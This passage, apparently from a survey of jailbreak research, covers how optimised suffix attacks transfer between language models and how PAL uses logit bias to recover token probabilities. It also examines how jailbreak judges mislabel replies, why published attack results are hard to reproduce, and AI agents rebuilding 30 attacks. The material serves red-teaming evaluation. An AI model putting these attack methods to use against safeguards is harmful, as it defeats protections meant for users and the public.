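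Trying several suffixes has a clearer effect. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a suffix optimised for one request on one model can work for many others. The best of 50 suffixes made on Llama-2 succeeded on 92% of requests to that model. The same set included suffixes that succeeded on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5.

These figures are compatible with the poor transfer that Meade and colleagues found, because a set of 50 suffixes can include one that transfers well even if most do not. But an attacker still has to identify that suffix, either by testing the set on the attacked model or by finding something measurable on the surrogate that predicts transfer.

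BOSS, a method by Xiao and colleagues that searches over many short runs, tries to improve transfer by selecting suffixes according to their losses on the surrogate model. With Llama-2 as the surrogate, it raised GCG's average success rate on seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7%. Using BOSS's criteria only to choose the final suffix gave 66.6%, so most of the improvement came from that choice.

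BOSS improved the rate unevenly, raising it from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 and from 44.8% to 56.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only from 5.8% to 7.2% on Gemma-7B. The reported improvement with Yi-1.5-9B as the surrogate was similar, from 43.1% to 63.4%. However, the caption to those results describes all the standard deviations as placeholders, so they don't reliably show how much the runs varied.

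*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* adds a term to GCG's loss that targets the model's internal refusal mechanism. On Llama-3, this raised the success rate from 2% to over 56%. The resulting suffixes succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues measured a 31.5% success rate for GCG on Llama-3, rather than 2%, which suggests that part of the reported gain depends on how the researchers set up the baseline.

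### Guiding the search with both models

A transfer attack normally uses the attacked model only for the final test. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use it during the search as well. Their method starts from a suffix optimised on a surrogate and repeats these steps:

1. The surrogate's gradient provides a batch of 128 candidate suffixes.
2. The surrogate computes their losses, and the method keeps the best 32.
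3. The attacked model evaluates those 32, and the method continues from the one with the lowest loss.
4. As an option, the method trains the surrogate on the attacked model's replies, to make the two models more alike around the current suffix.

The surrogate's errors matter less in this attack than in an ordinary transfer attack, because the attack uses the surrogate only to generate and screen candidates, then selects the final one by testing them on the attacked model.

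The third step requires grey-box access, because the search needs the probability of each target token. OpenAI's interface then returned probabilities only for the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a constant $b$, called a logit bias, to a chosen token's raw score. Sitawarin and colleagues send the query once without the bias and once with it. If $p_1$ and $p'_1$ are the probabilities of the normally most likely token in the two queries, and $p'_y$ is the target token's probability with the bias, the target token's ordinary probability is

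$$\log p_y = \log p_1 + \log p'_y - \log p'_1 - b.$$

This works because the bias leaves the other tokens' raw scores unchanged. Suppose a model begins a weather report with "The" 80% of the time, and adding a bias of 10 to "Ahoy" raises the probability of "Ahoy" to 60% and lowers that of "The" to 32%. The formula gives "Ahoy" a probability of about 0.007% without the bias, far too low to appear among the top five tokens.

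Computing a complete loss this way takes two queries per target token. With 32 candidates and a typical target of 18 tokens, a budget of 25,000 queries would last only 21 steps. PAL therefore stops evaluating a candidate as soon as the model's most likely token differs from the target, unless no other candidate gets further.

The researchers used Vicuna-7B as the surrogate and labelled every answer to the 50 requests by hand. RAL is a version that uses random swaps instead of the surrogate.

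| Method | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAL | 26% | Not reported | Not reported |
| PAL, fixed surrogate | 48% | 78% | 70% |
| PAL, updated surrogate | 42% | 84% | 74% |

Using a surrogate nearly doubled the success rate on Llama-2, the only model on which the researchers compared PAL with RAL. Updating the surrogate had no clear benefit. It changed the number of successes by two or three requests out of 50, in opposite directions on GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. It also raised the average cost of a first success on both versions of GPT-3.5, from $0.24 to $0.40 on the older one and from $0.53 to $0.88 on the newer.

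### A comparison of 13 attacks

In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues measured how well many kinds of attack transfer, though not GCG. They developed prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then tested them on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The best method, Andriushchenko and colleagues' combination of a hand-written prompt and random search, averaged 43.4%. PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, averaged 35.8%, and PAIR averaged 28.4%. Best-of-N averaged only 4.1%, as one might expect from a method that relies on finding a lucky variation for each model.

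All three tested models are open and fairly small, so 43% isn't an estimate of transfer to leading commercial systems. It also counts prompts that had failed on the model used to develop them. Xu and colleagues therefore report a transfer ratio as well,

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{success rate on the tested model}}{\text{success rate on the source model}}.$$

The average ratio was 0.46 for the best method, 0.90 for PAP and 1.34 for PAIR. A ratio above 1 means the prompts worked better on the tested models than on the source models. Xu and colleagues suggest this happens when the source model is safer, because a prompt that nearly works on it may succeed on a less safe model. The ratio can also be high because the source rate is very low. An attack that succeeds on 2.5% of requests to the source model and 10% to another has a ratio of 4, even though it mostly fails on both.

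### Why attacks transfer at all

Zou, Wang and colleagues later wrote in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that their suffixes transfer "for reasons not fully understood". There are three common explanations, which may all be partly right.

One explanation for transfer is that models learn similar internal representations, including similar mechanisms for refusing. A suffix that disables refusal in one model could then disable it in another, whatever the target response was. This idea is supported by the fact that some suffixes found by searching on a single request worked for many, and that the refusal-suppressing suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5. But the similarity must be limited, because even Yang and colleagues' improved attack, optimised on Llama-2, succeeded on only 5.2% of requests to Llama-3, a newer model from the same company.

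*When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* tested over 40 open models that accept both images and text, and found transferable image jailbreaks extremely difficult to obtain. This suggests that similar refusal mechanisms are not enough for an attack to transfer. Text attacks may transfer more often because words have much the same meaning to every language model, while an optimised image can exploit details of how one model processes pixels.

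Another explanation is shared training data. Sitawarin and colleagues note that many models learn from the same web text and that some open models also learn from the answers of commercial ones. Zou and colleagues cite a theory from image research that models trained on similar data may pick up the same useful but fragile patterns. Their own conjecture, that attacks made on Vicuna transfer well to ChatGPT because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers, has less support. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ordinary GCG attacks made on Llama-2 and Llama-3 succeeded on 57.3% and 46.8% of requests to GPT-3.5, about as often as the best single short suffix in 2023, so attacks on GPT-3.5 evidently didn't depend on a surrogate that had learned from ChatGPT. Updating the surrogate during the attack, as PAL does, didn't clearly help either, although such a small amount of training is a weak test of the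 conjecture.

The third explanation is that some prompts influence any model that follows instructions. This fits the strong results for hand-written prompts and persuasion, and the improvement from stating how the reply should begin. It may also apply to suffixes that look like gibberish. Zou and colleagues noticed that part of one suffix read like a rough instruction to begin by agreeing. Such structure seemed more common when they optimised on several requests and models. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that GPT-2 represented optimised triggers much like ordinary text on the topic they were meant to produce. The paper suggests that the model may treat the triggers as meaningful, but the study covered only GPT-2 and leaves transfer an open problem.

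The evidence is strongest for readable instructions, at least on weakly defended models. But the largest differences in Yang and colleagues' results are between the attacked models. With either Llama-2 or Llama-3 as the surrogate, their full method succeeded on 59% to 88% of requests to Qwen2, Yi, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but on only 11% to 17% of requests to Gemma and GPT-4. A high transfer rate may therefore reflect a weak attacked model more than any similarity between it and the surrogate.

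## Judging whether an attack succeeded

The choice of judge can change how large one attack's advantage over another appears, as it did for TAP and PAIR, and can even reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites a reversal in Andriushchenko and colleagues' results on two Claude models. Success rates were 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a language-model judge.

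A judge receives a response $R$ and a request $P$, and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. $P$ is normally the original request because, as Xu and colleagues explain, an attack may change the wording so much that the attack prompt no longer shows what the attacker wants. Some judges also receive the attack prompt. *TRAP* (2026), which scores its new attack with several judges, gives the attack prompt to two general-purpose models but not to HarmBench's classifier.

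### Five kinds of judge

Suppose an operator has told a cooking assistant not to recommend wine, and an attacker asks which wine to serve with trout. The attack succeeds only if the assistant recommends one, and every kind of judge can be wrong about whether it did.

| Judge | How it works | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Records a success if the reply contains no phrase from a list | Accepts "Pick a wine you like", but rejects "Sorry your trout is dry. Serve it with Riesling" |
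| Trained classifier | Applies patterns from labelled examples | Accepts a long paragraph about wine and fish that recommends nothing |
| Language model with a rubric | Rates qualities such as detail | Accepts a detailed description of a wine that doesn't exist |
| Guidelines for each request | Looks for listed points, such as the name of a grape | Rejects a particular bottle because the reply names no grape |
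| Person | Reads the reply | Accepts a confident but wrong answer, or disagrees with a colleague about "something white" |

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured how far several judges' scores differ from human ratings. They used 17 jailbreaks to collect 1,361 replies from four models, then compared each judge's scores with the median rating of five people. All scores run from 0 to 1.

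| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The last column compares each judge's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks with the human ranking. The negative value for refusal phrases means that jailbreaks this judge rated highly tended to be ones people considered less effective.

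HarmBench's classifier is a Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned for the task. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that it agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing any classifier on three unusual kinds of reply: refusals that turn into compliance, random harmless paragraphs, and answers to a different harmful request. Many earlier classifiers did badly on these. The paper also recommends scoring the final results with a judge that the attack did not use during its search.

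StrongREJECT instead has a language model reason about the reply and then give three ratings:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal always scores 0. If the cooking assistant answers "Pick a wine you like", the judge might rate it 0 for how specific it is and 0.75 for how convincing it is, which average to a score of 0.375. This reply would count as a failure in a study that requires a score above 0.5, but as a success in one that only checks replies against a list of refusal phrases.

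JailbreakBench, which Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses a language model as judge and standardises more of the test setup, including what access the attacker has. A standard judge is more accurate in some settings than in others, so some researchers test several judges before choosing one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six judges using 100 prompts and replies labelled by three experts, about half of them jailbreaks. Its selection criteria favoured judges with few false positives, even if that lowered the measured success rates of all the attacks. Luo and Han also compared four judges with human labels, using replies from both defended and undefended models.

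*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) has a separate guideline for each of 200 requests. Each guideline lists the things and steps that a useful answer would contain, 4.3 points on average. A language model checks the answer for these points, and the score is the share it finds. This replaces a vague question about harmfulness with several specific ones. Huang and colleagues report that scores from different judge models varied at least 76% less than under earlier rubrics. But someone has to write the guidelines, and a useful answer can use a method they don't cover.

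Human labels are the usual standard of comparison, but people also make mistakes. Two experts who labelled 700 replies for *GuidedBench* agreed on 93% of them. Human labels are also expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on labelling 1,361 replies, about $1.84 each. At that price, labelling 10,000 replies to a single request would cost about $18,000.

Language-model judges can also fail to return a usable verdict. When *TRAP* uses the judges from PAIR and TAP, it gives the lowest rating to any verdict the software can't read. This can only lower the measured success rate, because only the highest rating counts as a success. Huang and colleagues gave the highest score to the 2.44% of replies that GPT-4o refused to judge because of their harmful content, which can only raise the success rate.

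### What 37 studies used

Huang and colleagues reviewed 37 widely cited or prominently published jailbreak studies from 2022 onwards. At least 23 took requests from all or part of AdvBench, the collection from the original GCG paper. At least 16 judged success by checking for refusal phrases, either alone or with another judge. Another 16 or so used a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 as a judge, but the models and instructions differed. Only a handful used human labels. Huang and colleagues suspect researchers keep using AdvBench and refusal phrases because earlier papers did, which makes new results easier to compare with old ones.

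Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench ask for bomb-making instructions. An attack that works on one of these probably works on the others, so they add less information than 24 different requests would.

A request may also be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from another large comparison, including ordinary questions about dating apps. They judged that answering only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The plain requests "succeeded" on 31% to 52% of attempts, depending on the model. Even a perfect judge of compliance would produce a misleading result on such requests.

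### Answers that comply but are useless

Suppose 100 replies to an attack include 40 refusals, 40 that comply but contain nothing useful, and 20 that give what the attacker wanted. The success rate is 60% if the judge counts every reply except refusals as a success, and 20% if it counts only the useful ones.

When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate on GPT-4 for an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, most of the replies were vacuous or incoherent. In two further experiments, jailbreaks that got past safety training also tended to make models less capable, which can lower the quality of their answers.

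Huang and colleagues tested how often judges accept five kinds of failed reply. The table gives false-positive rates.

| Failed reply | Refusal phrases | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then refuses | 8% | 31% | 22% | 6% |
| Gives only general advice | 36% | 13% | 25% | 9% |
| Rewords the request | 88% | 64% | 17% | 5% |
| Produces garbled text | 74% | 36% | 11% | 4% |
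| Answers a different question | 73% | 22% | 39% | 7% |

The comparison may favour the guidelines, because Huang and colleagues defined failure partly by whether a reply lacked the content their guidelines look for. A language model also sorted the replies into these groups, and a few replies contained some harmful information. Still, the differences are large, and no earlier judge did best on every kind of failure.

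Under the *GuidedBench* guidelines, the best of ten attacks averaged 29%, although some of the methods had reported success rates above 90%. Earlier judges' errors explain only part of this gap. *GuidedBench* also uses different requests, and it scores an attack by the average share of listed points found in the replies, not by the share of requests that succeed. An attack that always produced half the listed points would score 50%, while another judge might count all of those replies as successes.

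### Judges near chance on difficult replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on the replies that attacks produce. Developers usually check a judge on a fixed collection of replies, but three things change when researchers use it to compare attacks. Attacks can distort the text, each model has its own style, and some topics are harder to judge than others. The paper calls these attack shift, model shift and data shift.

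The researchers tested 100 HarmBench requests on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both as plain requests and with four attacks: GCG, GCG with the REINFORCE objective, Best-of-N and PAIR. They kept only replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge scored above 0.5, because labelling all the refusals would have used up the budget. People then rated these replies from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance. Replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if the information was wrong.

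The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves, and paid workers who had passed a quiz labelled another 4,272. That makes 6,642 labels, although the paper also gives the total as 6,442. A check of 90 of the workers' assignments found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but swaps their shares, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts fit its statement that higher ratings were rarer. If the counts are correct, people rejected nearly four in five replies that StrongREJECT's judge had accepted.

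The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They used 2,746 replies, split evenly between harmful and harmless for every combination of model and attack, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

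Changing JailJudge's threshold for a positive verdict would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one 64% of the time for GCG and 48% of the time for GCG with REINFORCE.

These near-chance results come only from replies that StrongREJECT's judge had already accepted, so the easy refusals were missing, and judges may do better on replies in general. The other judges may also rely on the same clues as StrongREJECT's, in which case the selection would remove much of what they can detect. Souly and colleagues' data show a similar pattern, with HarmBench's average error at 0.09 over all replies but 0.24 on those that people rated as at least slightly harmful. Judges seem good at recognising refusals but much worse at telling whether other replies are harmful, and those other replies are the ones that a study is most likely to report as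 successes.

### False positives over many attempts

If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 failed attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

Repeated attempts raise the false success rate if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge instead wrongly marked every reply to 2% of requests as a success, and made no other errors, the rate would stay at 2% after any number of attempts. Real errors probably fall between these two cases. Varying the prompt makes the replies more diverse, which gives the judge more chances to make a new mistake.

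*A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes much of Best-of-N's apparent advantage to this effect. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed. In their main example, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest. This casts doubt on comparisons that run Best-of-N with only an automatic judge, though it doesn't overturn Hughes and colleagues' original results, because they checked every apparent success by hand.

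Multiplying by precision can also overcorrect when a request has several positive verdicts, because the request counts as a success if just one reply is truly harmful. With a precision of 30% and independent errors, one positive verdict gives a 30% chance of a real success, while five give $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. The paper therefore recommends collecting several positive verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first.

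Combining judges is a less promising remedy. The researchers measured agreement by

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of judges that call a reply harmful. With four judges, $S$ is 1 if all agree, 0.19 if one disagrees and 0 if they split evenly. For several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong, so they seem to share some of the same weaknesses.

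The paper also offers two datasets. ReliableBench contains the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, with an average accuracy of 70%. Because the researchers chose the requests using this accuracy, judges may be less accurate on new replies. An evaluation limited to easy cases could also miss subtler harms. JudgeStressTest contains 971 replies that at most one judge labelled correctly, and is meant for developing better judges.

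The study covers only five attacks, four open models and requests from one benchmark. It doesn't test models with added defences, some of which produce garbled text that could confuse judges further. The study also found that human ratings of harmfulness did not rise as attacks progressed. This finding is limited because the selection by StrongREJECT's judge removed most of the refusals, which could hide an attack's main effect, turning refusals into answers.

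### Unequal errors and small samples

A judge's errors can create a difference between two equally vulnerable models. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 50% on each of two models. On the first, the judge counts 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes, so it records a 46% success rate. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%, so it records 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy doesn't show that it makes the second model look more vulnerable than the first. The same error can occur when comparing two attacks, for example if gibberish suffixes lead to more hallucinated answers that the judge mistakes for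 successes.

If researchers know $t$ and $f$, they can estimate the true rate as

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{t - f}.$$

They have to estimate both error rates separately for each model and attack. The correction also becomes very unstable when $t$ and $f$ are close, as they are for a judge that performs near chance.

Small test sets add random error. If an attack succeeds on 41 of 50 requests, the success rate is 82%, and the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of

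$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{50}} \approx 11 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%, even with a perfect judge. At least seven of the 37 studies in Huang and colleagues' review used a 50-request subset of AdvBench. Using 200 requests would halve the margin to about five points, but it would not reduce the judge's systematic errors.

### What to report with a success rate

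Success rates can be misleading when attacks get different numbers of attempts. Generation Exploitation, a 2023 attack that varies how the model samples its replies, had a reported success rate of 89% on Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But it sampled 392 replies per request and used a scoring model to pick one, while GCG got a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a 1% chance of success per sample has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 samples.

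They repeated the experiment on two Llama-2 models, taking 49 samples under each setting. The success rate for a single sample stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 samples rose with temperature. This happens because successes can spread over more requests without changing the average. If one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do, 49 samples per request still produce a success for only 20% of requests, whereas if every request has a 20% chance each time, almost all of them succeed at least once. A study therefore has to report both the temperature and the number of samples.

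Repeated sampling also makes a useful baseline. With 50 samples at a temperature of 2.0, plain requests to Llama-2-7B had a success rate of 83%, close to the 88% that an earlier study reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two studies used different judges, and the 83% comes from the 160 requests that included harmless questions, so it is weak evidence about Llama-2's safety. But it shows that an attack with many attempts needs to beat plain requests repeated as many times.

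Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of generated tokens could also shift the success rate, by up to 30% when the judge searched for phrases. If the cooking assistant writes "Sure, here is a wine for trout" and then declines to name one, a short token limit cuts off the refusal and the judge records a success. HarmBench sets the limit at 512 tokens, by which point the measured rate has largely settled.

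The number of attempts doesn't measure how much computation an attack used, and the number of queries to the attacked model leaves out the computation used by attacker models, judges and earlier training. Reporting each of these separately, with success rates at several levels of computation, would let readers compare two attacks that used the same amount.

Researchers also need to save the result of each attempt and the settings that produced it. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the data saved from earlier experiments was not detailed enough for them to recalculate the success rates.

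## Rebuilding published attacks and comparing them

To compare a new attack with older ones, researchers usually have to rebuild the older ones from papers, published code or both. If a rebuilt attack succeeds less often than the original did, the cause may be a more robust target model or something as small as a missing whitespace token.

### Settings that have to match

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 HarmBench requests, changing one setting at a time from a reference version. They counted an attack as successful if the suffix from any of the 250 steps worked, so their success rates aren't comparable with those from tests of only the final suffix.

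| Version of GCG | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Default template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a widely used implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the suffix | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With 100 requests, each rate has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points, so only the missing system message has a clear effect. The other differences may be partly due to chance, but some are about as large as AttnGCG's reported gain over GCG.

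A missing whitespace token caused a larger error. Llama-2 begins every reply with this token, but its tokeniser doesn't automatically add it to the target response. If the target leaves it out, the search has to make the whitespace token unlikely before "Sure" can open the reply. After 250 steps, GCG succeeded on 63% of requests when the target lacked the token and 91% when the target included it. The mistake is hard to notice because the token disappears when software turns the reply into text.

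GCG can also produce a suffix that nobody could type, because it works with token numbers and a chat interface accepts only text. For example, the search may choose the tokens "cap" and "tain", which read "captain" as text. The tokeniser may turn that word into a single token, in which case the model never receives the suffix that the search tested. GCG therefore decodes each candidate, encodes it again and drops it if the tokens change. Geisler and colleagues mention that GCG keeps the whole batch if every candidate in it changes, an exception that is easy to miss.

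This check usually covers only the suffix. If a request ends in "rain" and the suffix begins with "bow", the two may merge into "rainbow" even though the suffix alone passes the check. The attack library introduced in *AdversariaLLM* (2025) encodes the whole conversation instead. Over 750,000 candidates, its filter rejected 56.4%, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG. The extra rejections affected 94% of runs. But in Beyer and colleagues' test, the stricter filter changed the success rate by only one point, so this error seems to matter less than the whitespace token.

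Even a system prompt unrelated to safety can change an attack's success rate. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, developed attack prompts under a default setup, then sent them to models whose system prompts described a personality. On Llama-2-7B, a system prompt describing a conscientious personality raised the success rate of Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack from 2% to 58%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of another attack, AutoDAN, fell from 54% to as low as 2% with personality prompts.

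In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher rate than the default. If the six setups ranked in random order, this would happen in about 17.5 of the 21, so the sizes of the largest changes are stronger evidence than the count. The 2% rate without an added personality is also far below the 50% to 100% originally reported for this attack on the same model, so the rerun already differed greatly from the original.

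Numerical precision matters because rounding slightly changes the model's scores. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the change can decide which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Processing several prompts in one batch can have a similar effect. *AdversariaLLM* compared batched replies with replies generated one at a time, always taking the most likely token. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two agreed for an average of 7.5 tokens with the standard software and 53 with the library's replacement, but on Phi-3-mini the replacement reduced agreement from 55 tokens to 46.

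Decoding settings often come from the software's defaults instead of the paper. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran Llama-2-7B in Ollama, a program for using open models locally, at its default temperature of 0.8. With one reply per request, none of 50 unaltered requests succeeded. With 100 replies per request, their language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of requests, while a researcher who read the replies informally put the share at about 42%. An attack that retries until it succeeds is therefore a different attack from one that sends the same prompt once.

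Commercial models also change after an attack is published. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that the GCG prompts released with JailbreakBench had a success rate of only about 5% on GPT models in June 2024, and gives safety patches as the likely reason. Running an open model through a hosted service instead of locally changed the success rate by no more than three percentage points.

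Researchers can check for all of these errors with harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues asked several models for a blog post about a software library and measured the loss on an opening that began with "Sure". The loss varied widely and was extremely high for several models with extra safety training. A high loss on a harmless request shows that the target is unnatural for the model or that the setup is wrong. The table lists similar checks that use "Ahoy, captain" as the target response.

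| Setting | How a mismatch shows | Harmless check |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The loss starts high and falls slowly | Ask for a pirate greeting and compare the reply with the target, token by token |
| System prompt | A saved prompt works in one setup and fails in another | Send one saved greeting prompt under each system prompt |
| Tokenisation | The suffix works as token numbers but not as text | Decode the whole conversation, encode it again and compare |
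| Precision and batching | The most likely reply changes | Generate the greeting alone, in a batch and at each precision, and find the first different token |
| Decoding | Repeated runs give different success rates | Sample 100 replies and count those that contain the target |
| Retries | The rates match only after more attempts | Plot successes against the number of attempts |
| Model version | A saved prompt stops working although the code is the same | Keep a set of harmless prompts and replies, and rerun it on every test date |
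| Unstated defaults | The rebuilt search makes different choices from the original | Start both programs from the same suffix and random seed, and compare the first few steps |

Some templates insert the current date, so the model's input can change from one day to the next even if the code stays the same. *AdversariaLLM* therefore stores the complete list of tokens that the model receives at every step.

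### Rebuilding 30 attacks with AI agents

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks. The agents could read the original code for 22 of them and had only the paper for the other eight. The process has five steps:

1. **Plan.** One agent reads the paper, including its appendices, and lists the attack's steps, prompts and default settings.
2. **Code.** A second agent writes a module from this plan and runs a short test.
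3. **Audit.** A third agent compares the module with the plan line by line, without running it. If anything is missing or different, the module goes back to the second agent, up to a fixed number of times.
4. **Test.** The system runs the module under the paper's conditions, with the same attacked model, the same collection of requests and, where practical, the same judge.
5. **Repair.** If the success rate is more than ten percentage points below the published one, another agent looks for the cause and gets one attempt to fix it.

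Building a module took 28 minutes on average. For complicated attacks, the result depended heavily on the plan. When a different model, Kimi-K2.5, was the planner, the success rate of one multi-turn attack fell from 100% to 46%. The rate was 94% with no plan, so Kimi-K2.5's plan was worse than none. Changing the planner in the same way made almost no difference on a simple attack.

### Why a small average gap misleads

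The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. But the average absolute gap was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20. Six of the 30 gaps were larger than ten points.

The average gap is small because gaps in opposite directions cancel, so it can hide large gaps on individual attacks. By the rates in the paper, 14 attacks did better than published and 14 did worse. The gains add up to 92.5 points and the losses to 84.8, a net gain of 7.7 points across 30 attacks. Three of the printed gaps don't match the rates beside them, and correcting them raises the average size of the gap, ignoring direction, to 5.9 points.

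The repair step also raises the average, because the system repairs only attacks that fall short. On the six repaired attacks, the mean gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the average over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points; without repairs, it would have been about −1.5. The system has no similar step for finding out why a module does too well.

A rebuilt attack that outperforms the original has also failed to reproduce it. The largest gap, +20 points, came from a module that retried more persistently than the original and produced fewer invalid prompts. This module may be a better attack than the published one, but a researcher who used it as a baseline would be comparing a new method with a version that the original designers never tested.

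Even a perfect match in success rates is weak evidence that two programs implement the same attack. Half of the 30 published rates were above 90%, where many different attacks would look alike. Fang and colleagues therefore checked four modules against the original code by hand. They found altered default settings and some unused extra code, but no change to how the attacks work. For another attack, they compared the original and rebuilt versions on three requests, and both succeeded on the same two after similar numbers of attempts.

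### What the original code adds

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers reported an average of 77.0%. The code made a difference of about five percentage points for two of the simpler attacks and nearly 49 for the multi-turn attack that had done poorly because of a bad plan.

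The code clearly made the rebuilt attacks stronger, but it hardly brought their average closer to the published one. The rebuilt average was 10.5 points below the published average without the code and 9.3 points above it with the code. The researchers also chose some of the five attacks because their rebuilt versions improved most on the published rates, so the code's benefit looks larger than it would for a typical attack.

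Across the full set of 30, the eight attacks rebuilt from papers alone fell short of their published rates by an average of 4.5 points, while the 22 with code exceeded theirs by 2.0. This is a rough check because the two groups contain different attacks, but the direction is the same.

Fang and colleagues attribute the benefit mostly to small choices in the code, such as defaults, retry rules and the exact format of a prompt. One attack did not improve after repair, and its success rate stayed 16 points below the published one, although its main steps already matched the original code. The researchers suspect the remaining differences are in message formatting and limits on reply length, which their repair step didn't cover.

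### The same attacks on ten models

The researchers then ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Mean success rate | Lowest and highest by attack | Attacks that never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% to 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% to 94% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% to 82% | 15 |

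The mean success rate across attacks is a poor guide to the worst case. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, completely resisted half of the attacks, but one attack succeeded on 82% of requests. An attacker can choose the method that works, so a fair summary of robustness should include the highest success rate as well as the mean.

The differences between models also depend on who developed the attacks and when. Fang and colleagues kept each attack's published settings, and most of the papers came out before GPT-5.1. That model's lower rate may therefore be partly due to nobody having adjusted the attacks to it.

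The best type of search depended on the model attacked. On GPT-4, attacks that use the model's replies to revise their prompts averaged 71.5%, while those that sample many independent variations averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, the sampling attacks did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8% for those that revise their prompts.

However, the sampling group behind this reversal contains only five attacks, and two of them are versions of the same method. Those two succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests to GPT-5.1, so the other three must have averaged about 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks that use feedback. The results show that one method works unusually well on GPT-5.1, but not that sampling works well in general.

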